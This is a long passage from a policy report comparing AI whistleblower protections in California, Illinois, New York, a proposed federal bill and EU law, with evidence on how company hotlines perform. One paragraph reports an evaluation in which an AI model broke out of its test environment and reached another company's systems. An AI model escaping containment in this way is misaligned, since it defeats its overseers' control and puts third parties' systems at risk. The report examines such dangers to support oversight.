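SB 53 does not require the attorney general to investigate a report or reply to the person who made it. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its safety framework, but LawAI sees no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law. The biologist might therefore make a protected report to an official who has no power to act on it.

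Beginning January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymized, combined information about covered employees' disclosures. It will include only disclosures that the attorney general has reviewed, so it will not show how many employees used their companies' internal channels. It will also omit disclosures from staff who are not covered employees.

### What other staff can still report

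California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law also forbids retaliation against someone the employer believes has made a report or may make one, as Kodama and Chen's guide shows.

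SB 53 made California's general whistleblower law more useful at AI labs by creating new violations to report. For example, if a large developer releases a model without a test that its safety framework requires, any of its employees in California can now report the breach under the general law.

| Who is reporting | A breach of SB 53 | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Biologist on the safety team | Protected by SB 53 and the general law | Protected by SB 53 |
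| Engineer outside risk work | Protected by the general law | Not protected by either |
| Contractor | Not protected by either | Not protected by either |

A contractor who works full-time for one lab on a long contract might persuade a court that he is really an employee. According to LawAI, both laws apply only to employment contracts under California law, so a Google DeepMind researcher with a British contract would have to rely on British law.

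Whether the engineer is protected depends on details she may not know. She is protected if her company lied about the test result, but perhaps not if it said nothing. Before she reports, she would benefit from asking a lawyer whether the facts she has suggest a violation.

### Testing the published policies against SB 53

Among frontier labs, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published reporting policies detailed enough to compare with the statute. The table compares Anthropic's policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy with OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The entry on Anthropic and outside authorities comes from the Future of Life Institute's assessment.

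| What SB 53 requires | OpenAI's published policy | Anthropic's published policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports of catastrophic dangers | Yes | Only if the danger involves a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anonymous reports of SB 53 violations | Yes | Only if they also breach the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Monthly updates to the complainant | An update within 30 days for misconduct; for safety concerns, only notice that the review has ended | None stated |
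| Quarterly sharing with officers and directors | None stated | Quarterly updates to the board; other officers not mentioned |
| Keeping reports from accused officers and directors | A general check for conflicts of interest | A different recipient for reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer; no rule stated for the quarterly updates |
| Freedom to report to state and federal authorities | Yes, including the attorney general's hotline | Yes |
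| Posted or yearly notice of rights | None stated | None stated |

OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the subjects that employees can report, but worse on informing the board. Neither company promises the monthly updates that the statute requires. OpenAI's 30-day update would be enough if the company resolved a misconduct case within a month, but a complainant whose case lasted 90 days would be entitled to more updates.

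OpenAI's review of safety concerns fits SB 53 less well. The law requires monthly updates on the company's "investigation", but OpenAI says its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. SB 53 does not define the word, so a court might count the review as an investigation. Either way, a complainant who hears nothing until the review ends has not received a monthly update.

These gaps do not prove that either company is breaking the law. SB 53 requires a large developer to have the process but not to publish it, and Anthropic handles other legal violations under policies it has not made public. Those policies could include an anonymous channel for catastrophic dangers. OpenAI could also send monthly updates without promising them in its policy. Both labs already use software that lets them write to anonymous complainants, so monthly updates would take little extra work.

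OpenAI goes further than SB 53 in one respect. Its ban on retaliation covers contractors, whom the statute omits.

Meta's planned process for AI risks closely follows SB 53's wording. If Meta is already a large frontier developer, its existing hotline has to meet the statute's requirements until the new process is ready.

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the signing to July 6, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* dates it to July 7. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but some duties, including independent audits, start a year later. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

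Illinois's SB 315 largely follows California's model. Morrison Foerster reports that it creates confidential reporting channels and protections for employees who raise AI safety concerns. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists "enhanced internal whistleblower reporting obligations" among the differences between SB 315 and the other states' laws. A lab that wants a single channel for its staff in both states may therefore have to do more than California requires.

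The audits could also help complainants. An employee who says her company skipped a test may be easier to believe if an independent auditor has found the same gap in the records.

Latham & Watkins says only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If this applies to the whistleblower provisions, a company would risk far larger penalties for retaliating than it does in California, but an employee could not sue under the Act. She would have to rely on the attorney general to take up her case or on another law.

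OpenAI endorsed SB 315, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Anthropic had supported California's bill, and its letter to legislators listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the bill's contents.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contains no whistleblower protections. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

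New York legislators dropped whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before passing it in June 2025. An early draft included them, as Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) reported in May, but the version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), has no section on whistleblowers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) incorrectly says that the later amendment removed a section protecting employees and contractors from retaliation.

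The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. An employee could use this route, but the office does not have to review her report. The definition of a critical safety incident also covers mostly harm that has already happened, so a warning about an unreleased model would seldom qualify.

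The omission matters less than it would in California, because New York's general whistleblower law is stronger. According to LawAI, the New York law covers contractors as well as employees, and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. The danger can be to a single person. The contractor in the earlier example would therefore have a better claim in New York than in California, even though only California has a special rule for AI whistleblowers.

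### Should the protection be narrow?

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued against any special rules for AI workers in a letter reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They said existing law was robust and drew a clear line by protecting reports of illegal acts. They also wrote that researchers often disagree about what is risky and that "specific and substantial danger" is open to interpretation.

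The concern about false alarms is reasonable. A company may hesitate to dismiss a poor performer who has recently objected to a model's release, and an official who receives many weak warnings may miss a good one. But a rule that protects only reports of illegal acts leaves out dangers that break no law, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of those too.

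The industry groups also worried about trade secrets and security, mainly about the risk summaries that companies must send the state. An employee's report could contain equally sensitive test results. This is a good reason to restrict who receives the reports, as California has done, but a weaker reason to exclude contractors from protection. A contractor already knows the secret, and protecting him when he tells the attorney general would not allow him to tell a competitor.

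Cost is a more serious objection for small companies, which may not have staff to investigate complaints. SB 53 deals with this by requiring the internal channel only at companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

A better argument for limiting protection to risk staff is that they can judge a danger more accurately than a menu designer can, which LawAI counts as an advantage of the law. But the limit also creates the kind of uncertainty that the industry groups wanted to avoid, because many employees cannot tell whether they count as risk staff. California could keep its strict definition of catastrophic risk and still protect anyone at a lab, including contractors, who has reasonable cause to report one. That would exclude most trivial complaints while protecting the people a lab hires to find its worst problems.

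### Whether federal law could override the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on AI, and in March 2026 Cooley reported that the White House was urging it to do so. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* notes that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that raised the prospect of federal lawsuits against state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the states' laws remain in force unless Congress or a court acts. In July, Crowell & Moring thought federal AI legislation was unlikely in the near term.

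A court might also strike down a state law for interfering too much with commerce between states. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* considers New York's law more likely to survive such a challenge, because it applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. California's SB 53 has no such limit. Such a challenge might not reach the whistleblower provisions, which concern how companies treat their own employees, and SB 53 lets the rest of the law stand if a court invalidates one part.

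SB 53 also yields to a contract between a lab and a federal agency where the two strictly conflict. A secrecy clause in such a contract might therefore block an employee's report that the law would have protected on a commercial project.

If Congress preempted SB 53 entirely, covered employees would lose their right to report dangers that don't involve a violation of law. California's general whistleblower law might survive because it is not about AI, but it would protect fewer reports. A lab that ignored its safety framework would no longer be violating state law, so an employee who reported it would be protected only if the lab had broken some other law.

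## The proposed federal act and the European rules

Employees at AI labs whom no state law protects must rely on federal law, which protects private-sector whistleblowers only on specific subjects. A bill in Congress would add AI to those subjects. The European Union instead has a general whistleblower law, which has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026.

### The gap in federal law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud, and the Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report securities violations to the SEC. Other statutes cover subjects such as aviation safety and nuclear power. None was written for AI, so to be protected, an employee who thinks a model is dangerous has to show that the concern fits a violation these laws cover.

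*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a recent cybersecurity evaluation in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether federal law would have protected her. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" even when no rule has been broken, but it covers only government employees.

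One possible exception is the law that protects employees of federal contractors, whose complaints inspectors general investigate. It also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Several frontier AI labs have federal contracts, so their staff may already have some protection if they report such a danger to an inspector general or to Congress. But a court might require the danger to be related to the contract, and an employee could not be sure how the court would rule before she reported.

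### What the bill would let people report

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would close much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the House version, H.R. 3460.

The U.S. Senate bill would protect reports on two subjects. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. Technology counts as emerging if it matches or exceeds the state of the art. The bill would therefore protect an engineer who reported that her lab had left the weights of its newest model on a poorly secured server, even if nobody had stolen them. It probably would not protect her if the model were three years old.

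The second subject is an "AI violation", which means either of two things:

- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The second item covers dangerous but lawful conduct. Unlike California's SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not interpreted the same phrase in federal employment law as requiring a catastrophe.

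### The trouble with "appropriately respond"

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about the company's response. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, they argue that these words would require an employee to show both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and they expect courts to take years to settle the meaning. Meanwhile, a company could cite almost any measure it had taken, however weak, as proof that it had responded.

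The burden may be lighter than they suggest, because the bill protects anyone who reports conduct that she "reasonably believes" is an AI violation. She would have to prove only that a reasonable person in her position could have thought the company's response was inadequate, not that it was. A company could still dispute this at length, and she would have to pay a lawyer to respond.

The wording also causes a problem for early warnings. Suppose an engineer finds a dangerous capability and tells her manager the same day. The company has not yet had a chance to respond, so it has not failed to respond appropriately. If the manager fires her the next day for being difficult, the company could argue that her report described a danger but no AI violation. A court might reject this argument as contrary to the bill's purpose. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would remove the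 doubt and protect employees who report a problem while the company can still fix it.

### Who is covered and whom they can tell

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added contractors, but the original already included them. The bill applies to any employer engaged in commerce, regardless of its revenue or computing power, and defines artificial intelligence broadly. A hospital technician who reports that a diagnostic model is missing tumors could qualify for protection as easily as a researcher at OpenAI. The definition of an "artificial system" excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors.

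Outside evaluators are in a weaker position. Labs often let independent organizations test a model before release, and the testers may see that a lab has reported the results selectively. Gitau and colleagues point out that these testers have no employment relationship with the lab. The bill apparently bars a tester's own employer from punishing her for reporting the lab to a regulator, since it does not require the violation to be the employer's own. But the lab could stop giving her employer access to its models, which gives the employer a strong reason to discourage her from reporting.

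A covered person could report to:

- a regulatory official or the U.S. attorney general
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress
- her supervisor
- a colleague who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or deal with the problem.

The bill also protects people who testify or help in a government investigation. It does not protect an employee who refuses to carry out an unlawful order. It also does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist, no matter how serious the danger is or how many officials have ignored her.

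Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add violations of state AI laws to the bill, because its first kind of AI violation covers only federal law. As the bill stands, an employee who reported that her lab had broken its safety framework would have a claim only if the breach also involved a substantial and specific danger or violated a federal rule. Gitau and colleagues would also add state regulators to the list of recipients, though the existing phrase "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" may already include them, since it does not contain the word "federal".

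### From the Labor Department to court

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. The bill's procedure and burdens of proof come from a law that protects airline workers, and the burdens are the same as in the payments clerk's case.

The bill's rules on proof matter most in disputes over motive. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her departure was unrelated and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Under the bill, an employee in such a dispute could rely partly on the timing as evidence of retaliation, while the company would need strong evidence for its explanation.

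If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the employee did not cause the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

The bill bars lawsuits filed more than six years after the retaliation or more than three years after the employee learned, or should have learned, the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as allowing a lawsuit until the later of the first two dates, though the bill does not say so. Before suing, an employee must file a complaint with the Labor Department. The airline law gives workers 90 days to file that complaint, and the bill appears to adopt the same deadline. An employee who read only the bill might think she had years to act and lose her claim after three months. Congress could prevent this by writing a deadline for the first complaint into the bill.

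### What a successful employee would receive

An employee who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. The Labor Department or the court could also order any other appropriate remedy.

The bill does not mention equity, which makes up much of the pay at frontier labs. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If an engineer with that total pay receives half of it in equity and spends a year out of work before she wins her case, her award depends on what the court counts as back pay. If it counts only the cash, doubling it gives her about $557,000, the same amount she would have earned. If it counts the equity too, she gets about $1.1 million. Courts have disagreed about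 how to treat unvested equity. She might recover some of it as ordinary damages, but she could not count on that when deciding whether to report.

Both sums would be small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and the bill contains no separate fine for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose a retaliation fine of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $100 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

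They also want judges to be able to restore an employee to her job while her case continues. The airline law already lets the Labor Department order preliminary reinstatement when it finds reasonable cause to believe that a company retaliated, and the bill may carry this power over. Reinstatement would come too late for some foreign employees, because many AI researchers work in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, and those who lose their jobs may have to leave the country before the department finishes investigating. The bill does not address immigration status.

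### Rights that a contract cannot remove

No contract, policy or condition of employment could waive the rights in the bill. This ban would cover agreements that require private arbitration before an employee can seek relief. A company that punished someone for a protected report could not use a non-disclosure agreement to defeat that person's claim.

The company could still ask her to sign one. The bill makes such a term unenforceable but, unlike the SEC's Rule 21F-17, does not penalize a company for writing it. The omission is surprising because the sponsors justified the bill by pointing to restrictive agreements, and OpenAI's exit agreements worked mostly by frightening people. Gitau and colleagues propose adding a ban modeled on the SEC's rule.

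### Support, opposition and progress in Congress

Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill to Senator Bill Cassidy, chair of the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, where the Senate had referred it. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's list of the groups includes the National Whistleblower Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Encode AI and the National Employment Law Project. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), a law firm's note for employers, dates the letter to June 10, 2025. The groups argued that Silicon Valley insiders had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", and that lawmakers had needed this evidence to act.

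The business groups that opposed special rules for AI workers in California have made the fullest case against such laws. Their complaint that researchers disagree about what is dangerous applies more strongly to the federal bill, because the bill has no threshold for catastrophic harm. Their concern about small companies also applies more strongly. But the bill does not require any company to set up a reporting channel, so an employer that never retaliates would have few costs.

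Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed both versions of the bill as "Introduced" on June 16, 2026, thirteen months after Grassley filed his. Later that month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Senators submitted at least 90 amendments to the defense bill on June 24 alone, according to the Congressional Record (2026), and the Senate set them all aside for possible later action.

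In July, Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill because they objected to the administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). By October 6, the two chambers were reconciling their versions (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), a comparison published on October 15, still used the Senate text that the Armed Services Committee had approved. Grassley and Coons had offered their amendment after the committee finished that text, so the full Senate or the negotiators would have to add it.

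In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a third proposal, a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which includes a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). AI employees in California could gain a federal claim but lose some of the protection they have under SB 53.

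### The European Whistleblower Directive

The European Union adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019. A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, so an employee in Dublin relies on an Irish statute and one in Paris on a French one. The details differ, but every country must meet the same minimum standard.

The European rules require companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days, assign an impartial person or department to follow it up, and tell the person who made it what the company has done or plans to do within three months of the acknowledgment. Regulators must run channels too, with a similar timetable, but in justified cases they can take up to six months to respond. An employee may go straight to the regulator. Member states decide whether companies and regulators have to accept anonymous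 reports, but someone who reports anonymously and is later identified still has protection.

The directive covers more people than the American bill. It protects job applicants, shareholders, trainees, the staff of contractors and suppliers, and colleagues who help someone make a report. An evaluator whose organization works for a lab would have a much better claim in Europe.

The directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court must presume the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove it had justified grounds. The payments clerk who reported anonymously would have lost in the United States because she could not show that her supervisor knew. Under the directive, her employer would have to persuade the court that the demotion had another cause, although its ignorance of her report would be good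 evidence of that.

An employee who goes public keeps her protection in three cases. The first is when she has reported to a regulator, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The second is when she goes public without reporting first because she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The third is when she has good reason to expect that the regulator would expose her to retaliation or is unlikely to deal with the breach, for instance because it is colluding with the company.

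These conditions resemble the order that the "Right to Warn" letter proposed. The letter left open who would decide whether the earlier channels had failed, but under these conditions a court can decide that afterward. The employee bears the risk, because she has to judge whether a danger is "manifest" before she speaks, and if the court disagrees, she has already broken her confidentiality agreement.

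### Article 87 and the AI Office's tool

The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, privacy and financial services. The list did not include AI in 2019. Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the directive to reports of infringements of that act.

The act's duties for developers of general-purpose models had started a year earlier. During that year, an employee who reported a breach of those duties had clear protection only if the conduct also fell into one of the older areas, such as product safety. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, but it did not propose changing the date for Article 87.

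The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened its whistleblower tool on November 24, 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches in any official EU language, anonymously if they wish. A secure inbox lets them read updates and answer the office's questions without revealing who they are.

This resembles the software that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but reports go to a regulator. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

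### One report under three sets of rules

Suppose in January 2027 a privately owned AI lab is about to release a new model in the United States and Europe. A security engineer in San Francisco finds that an unskilled user could get the model to help disable the control systems of small water utilities. The lab's leaders read her results and add a filter, which she gets past in an afternoon. They describe the tests accurately to the public and investors and go ahead with the release. No American law forbids any of this. The engineer reports the danger, and the lab fires her two weeks later. A colleague in the Dublin office, who has the same role and evidence, makes the same report and is also fired.

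| Whom the engineer tells | San Francisco, current federal law | San Francisco, if the bill passes | Dublin, European rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Probably not protected | Protected | Protected if she reasonably believes the release breaches the AI Act |
| A regulator | Probably not protected | Protected | Protected on the same condition |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Protected only if she also meets the conditions for going public |

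Under current federal law, the San Francisco engineer has nothing to report to the SEC, because the lab misled nobody. Her best chance is the law for federal contractors, if the lab has a government contract and a court interprets that law broadly.

The bill would help her because she can describe a specific danger to water supplies and has tested the lab's filter and shown that it is weak. Her case would be harder if she had not tested the filter, or if the lab had added a strong one and she simply thought the remaining risk was too high.

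In Dublin, the result depends on whether the release is lawful under European rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include serious threats to public safety. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, belongs in this group. A filter that fails in an afternoon may well be inadequate mitigation, so conduct that is legal in the United States could be an infringement in Europe. The Dublin engineer needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach. Under the directive, conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule counts as a breach even if it doesn't plainly violate the rule.

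If the lab had clearly met its duties under the AI Act and the engineer still thought the release was reckless, the directive would probably not protect her, while the American bill might. The bill also covers dangers to national security, which the EU largely leaves to its member states.

The San Francisco engineer could also report to the AI Office, whose reporting tool is open to people outside Europe. The office might act on her report, but Irish employment law would probably not stop a California company from firing her in California. The bill might protect her, because it covers reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without specifying an American one, although a court could easily decide that Congress meant only domestic agencies.

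If the Dublin engineer went straight to a newspaper, she would have to argue that an attack on a water supply was an imminent or manifest danger. Her argument would be stronger on the day of the release than a month earlier, when the AI Office would still have time to intervene.

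## What the evidence shows about whether channels work

Laws and company policies set out what should happen when an employee reports a problem, but they do not show how often employees use a channel, how often their reports turn out to be right, or what happens to those employees afterward. AI labs have published almost nothing on these points. The best evidence comes from ordinary companies, and most of it concerns fraud and workplace disputes.

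### How fraud comes to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly asks investigators about their cases. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organizations they worked for. The cases come from 143 countries and territories, and investigators handled them between January 2024 and September 2025.

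Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. Internal audits, the next most common method, found 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed about 24% of all the frauds. Customers and vendors supplied most of the other tips.

In one survey, organizations with a hotline or another formal way to report lost a median of $100,000 per fraud and took 11 months to discover it, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. The difference may not be entirely due to the hotlines, because organizations that set one up may also have better auditors and tighter controls on spending. The survey also excludes frauds that nobody discovered.

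Many frauds are detected through tips, but not especially early. The median fraud detected through a tip had lasted 12 months, compared with seven for automated transaction monitoring and six for surveillance. An AI lab can release several models in 12 months, so a warning that took this long could easily come too late.

There is a bigger problem with applying these results to AI safety. When an employee steals from a company, the company is the victim, and its leaders usually want to know. When an engineer reports that a lab rushed its safety tests, the rushing may have helped the lab beat a competitor, so its leaders have less reason to welcome the report. A channel that works well for reporting theft may work much worse for this kind of complaint.

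### Internal reports and later lawsuits

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The data came from NAVEX, whose software Anthropic uses for anonymous reports. Stubben and Welch could see each report's type and outcome but not its text.

Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of the reports. Only 0.7% were about accounting, even though Congress in 2002 required public companies to set up these systems to catch accounting problems.

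Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and that the amounts involved were smaller, after adjusting for other differences between companies. This is what we would expect if reports help managers fix problems early. If companies received more reports mainly because they had more problems, they should have faced more fines and lawsuits later.

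This does not prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. A well-run company may both encourage its staff to speak up and break fewer laws, and statistical adjustments cannot fully account for how well a company is run. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment* quotes the researchers as saying that companies with weak governance, weak internal controls or rapid growth were less likely to use their systems actively. Companies with weak controls would probably face more lawsuits with or without a hotline. The finding about rapid growth is a concern for AI labs, which have grown very quickly.

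The study is stronger evidence against the idea that a large number of hotline reports indicates a bad company. Stubben and Welch (2018) argue in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* that a large number can show that management is trying to address problems early. Some executives apparently disagree. A NAVEX article (2018) describes leadership teams whose stated goal was to receive no reports, and points out that a company can easily achieve this by not telling employees about the system.

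Researchers cannot easily assign hotlines to companies at random, but they can run experiments with volunteers. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) bases the conclusion in its title on a laboratory experiment in which internal punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as the paper says it usually is in practice. It also warns that such systems can make a company look compliant when misconduct is common. The result is only suggestive because volunteers in a laboratory do not risk their careers, but it fits the common observation that people stop reporting when nothing happens.

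### What company hotlines receive

The largest set of hotline statistics is NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). It covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations with about 77 million employees received in 2025.

| Measure | Median organization, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 |
| Share of reports that are anonymous | 55% |
| Share of anonymous reports whose author came back to the system | 31% |
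| Share of allegations substantiated | 44% |
| Share substantiated when the complainant gave a name | 50% |
| Share substantiated when the report was anonymous | 34% |
| Days to close a case | 28 |

The median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees is the highest NAVEX has recorded, but rates vary widely. The middle half of organizations received between 0.71 and 4.36 reports per 100 employees.

NAVEX sells hotlines and the software that manages them, so it has a commercial interest in treating a high volume of reports as healthy. It describes the record figure as a sign of stronger reporting cultures, but the numbers alone are not enough to establish that. The counts are probably reliable because they come from the software, although NAVEX's customers may take reporting more seriously than other companies. Safecall (2026), another hotline vendor, found that a similar share of reports, 56%, were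 anonymous.

ACFE found that only 14% of fraud tips were anonymous, but this figure doesn't count the same thing as NAVEX's. ACFE counted tips that exposed a fraud, including those from customers and from employees who told a supervisor. In NAVEX's data, 71% of web reports were anonymous in the median organization, but only 3% of reports made in other ways, such as in a conversation.

The substantiation rates probably overstate how often anonymous reports are substantiated, because NAVEX leaves out cases closed for lack of information, and anonymous reports are more likely to end that way. Even so, a rate of one third is high enough that a company would miss many valid reports by ignoring anonymous ones.

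Companies substantiated a much smaller share of retaliation complaints, only 16%. Retaliation is hard to prove, as government employees also find, and some of these complaints must have been mistaken. But companies were also judging accusations against their own managers, and the figures cannot show how much that affected the result.

### Why a busy hotline can be a good or a bad sign

The number of reports a company receives depends on how much wrongdoing employees see and how much of it they report, so a rise in reports alone doesn't show which of the two changed. Suppose employees notice 100 problems one year and report 30 of them, and the next year they make 60 reports. They may have noticed 100 problems again but reported 60% of them because they trust the hotline more. Or the company may be getting worse, and they noticed 200 problems and still reported 30%.

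The company may also have changed how it counts reports. Organizations that record reports from every source, including conversations with managers, had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 for those that record only web and telephone reports. A company that starts counting every source could therefore double its reporting rate even if its employees' behavior stays the same.

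To tell whether a change in hotline reports reflects trust or wrongdoing, a company needs a measure that does not depend on the hotline. The most direct is an anonymous survey that asks employees whether they saw misconduct in the past year and, if so, whether they reported it. The National Business Ethics Survey did this for American workers in 2011. According to CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers*, 45% had observed wrongdoing, and 65% of those had reported it. If the share of witnesses who report rises while the share of employees who see misconduct stays level, employees probably trust the channel more. If the share who see misconduct rises, wrongdoing has probably increased. Audits can also help, since they find some problems that nobody reported.

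Other signs are weaker. A falling share of anonymous reports suggests that employees feel safer giving their names, but it could also mean that those who want to stay anonymous have stopped reporting. A rising substantiation rate may mean better reports or better investigators. A company that wanted to suppress complaints could also keep the rate low by finding most of them unsupported. The volume of complaints to an inspector general is just as ambiguous.

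### How many reports a lab of 3,000 people should expect

Suppose an AI lab has 3,000 employees. NAVEX's rates give these estimates:

| Comparison | Reports per 100 employees | Reports a year at the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all organizations | 1.65 | 50 |
| Median of organizations with 2,500 to 5,999 employees | 1.01 | 30 |
| Lower end of the middle half of all organizations | 0.71 | 21 |
| Upper end of the middle half of all organizations | 4.36 | 131 |

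The second row is the best guide. Small organizations raise the overall median, partly because NAVEX includes only organizations that received at least 10 reports in the year. A company with 200 employees needs five reports per 100 employees to appear in the data, while a lab with 3,000 needs only 0.33, so small companies with few reports are left out. The median for organizations of the lab's size was similar a year earlier, at 0.92, according to NAVEX's *2025 Whistleblowing and Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025).

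If the lab receives 30 reports, about 16 or 17 will be anonymous at the usual rate. Roughly two will be questions, which make up 8% of contacts in NAVEX's data. Investigators might substantiate about 12 of the remaining 28, or fewer if some contain too little information.

Product quality and safety made up 0.69% of all reports in the 2026 data. If the lab resembled an ordinary company, its 30 reports a year would include one on that subject about every five years. A lab that builds potentially dangerous models should receive more of these reports, but no benchmark shows how many.

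If the lab receives no reports on any subject for a year, chance is unlikely to be the reason. Even an organization near the bottom tenth of NAVEX's range, with 0.3 reports per 100 employees, would receive nine. More likely explanations are that employees do not know about the channel, do not trust it, or take their complaints to managers who never record them. The lab could find out by asking in an anonymous survey whether employees know how to report and whether they would. NAVEX's data do not show how many organizations of this size receive no reports, because NAVEX excludes organizations with fewer than 10.

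It is harder to interpret a year with 30 reports about harassment, expenses and rude managers, and none about AI safety. The 30 reports show that employees know about the channel. They may have raised safety concerns in launch meetings instead, as OpenAI prefers, and had them resolved there. But someone willing to report a colleague's false expense claim might be afraid to challenge a release that the chief executive wants. To find out, the lab would have to ask employees about safety concerns separately.

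### How many whistleblowers tell their employer first

AIWI has argued that AI labs' internal channels deserve attention, citing two statistics it credits to the SEC: people reported internally first in 75% of successful SEC whistleblower cases in 2021, and 95% of retaliation cases involve people who had reported internally first.

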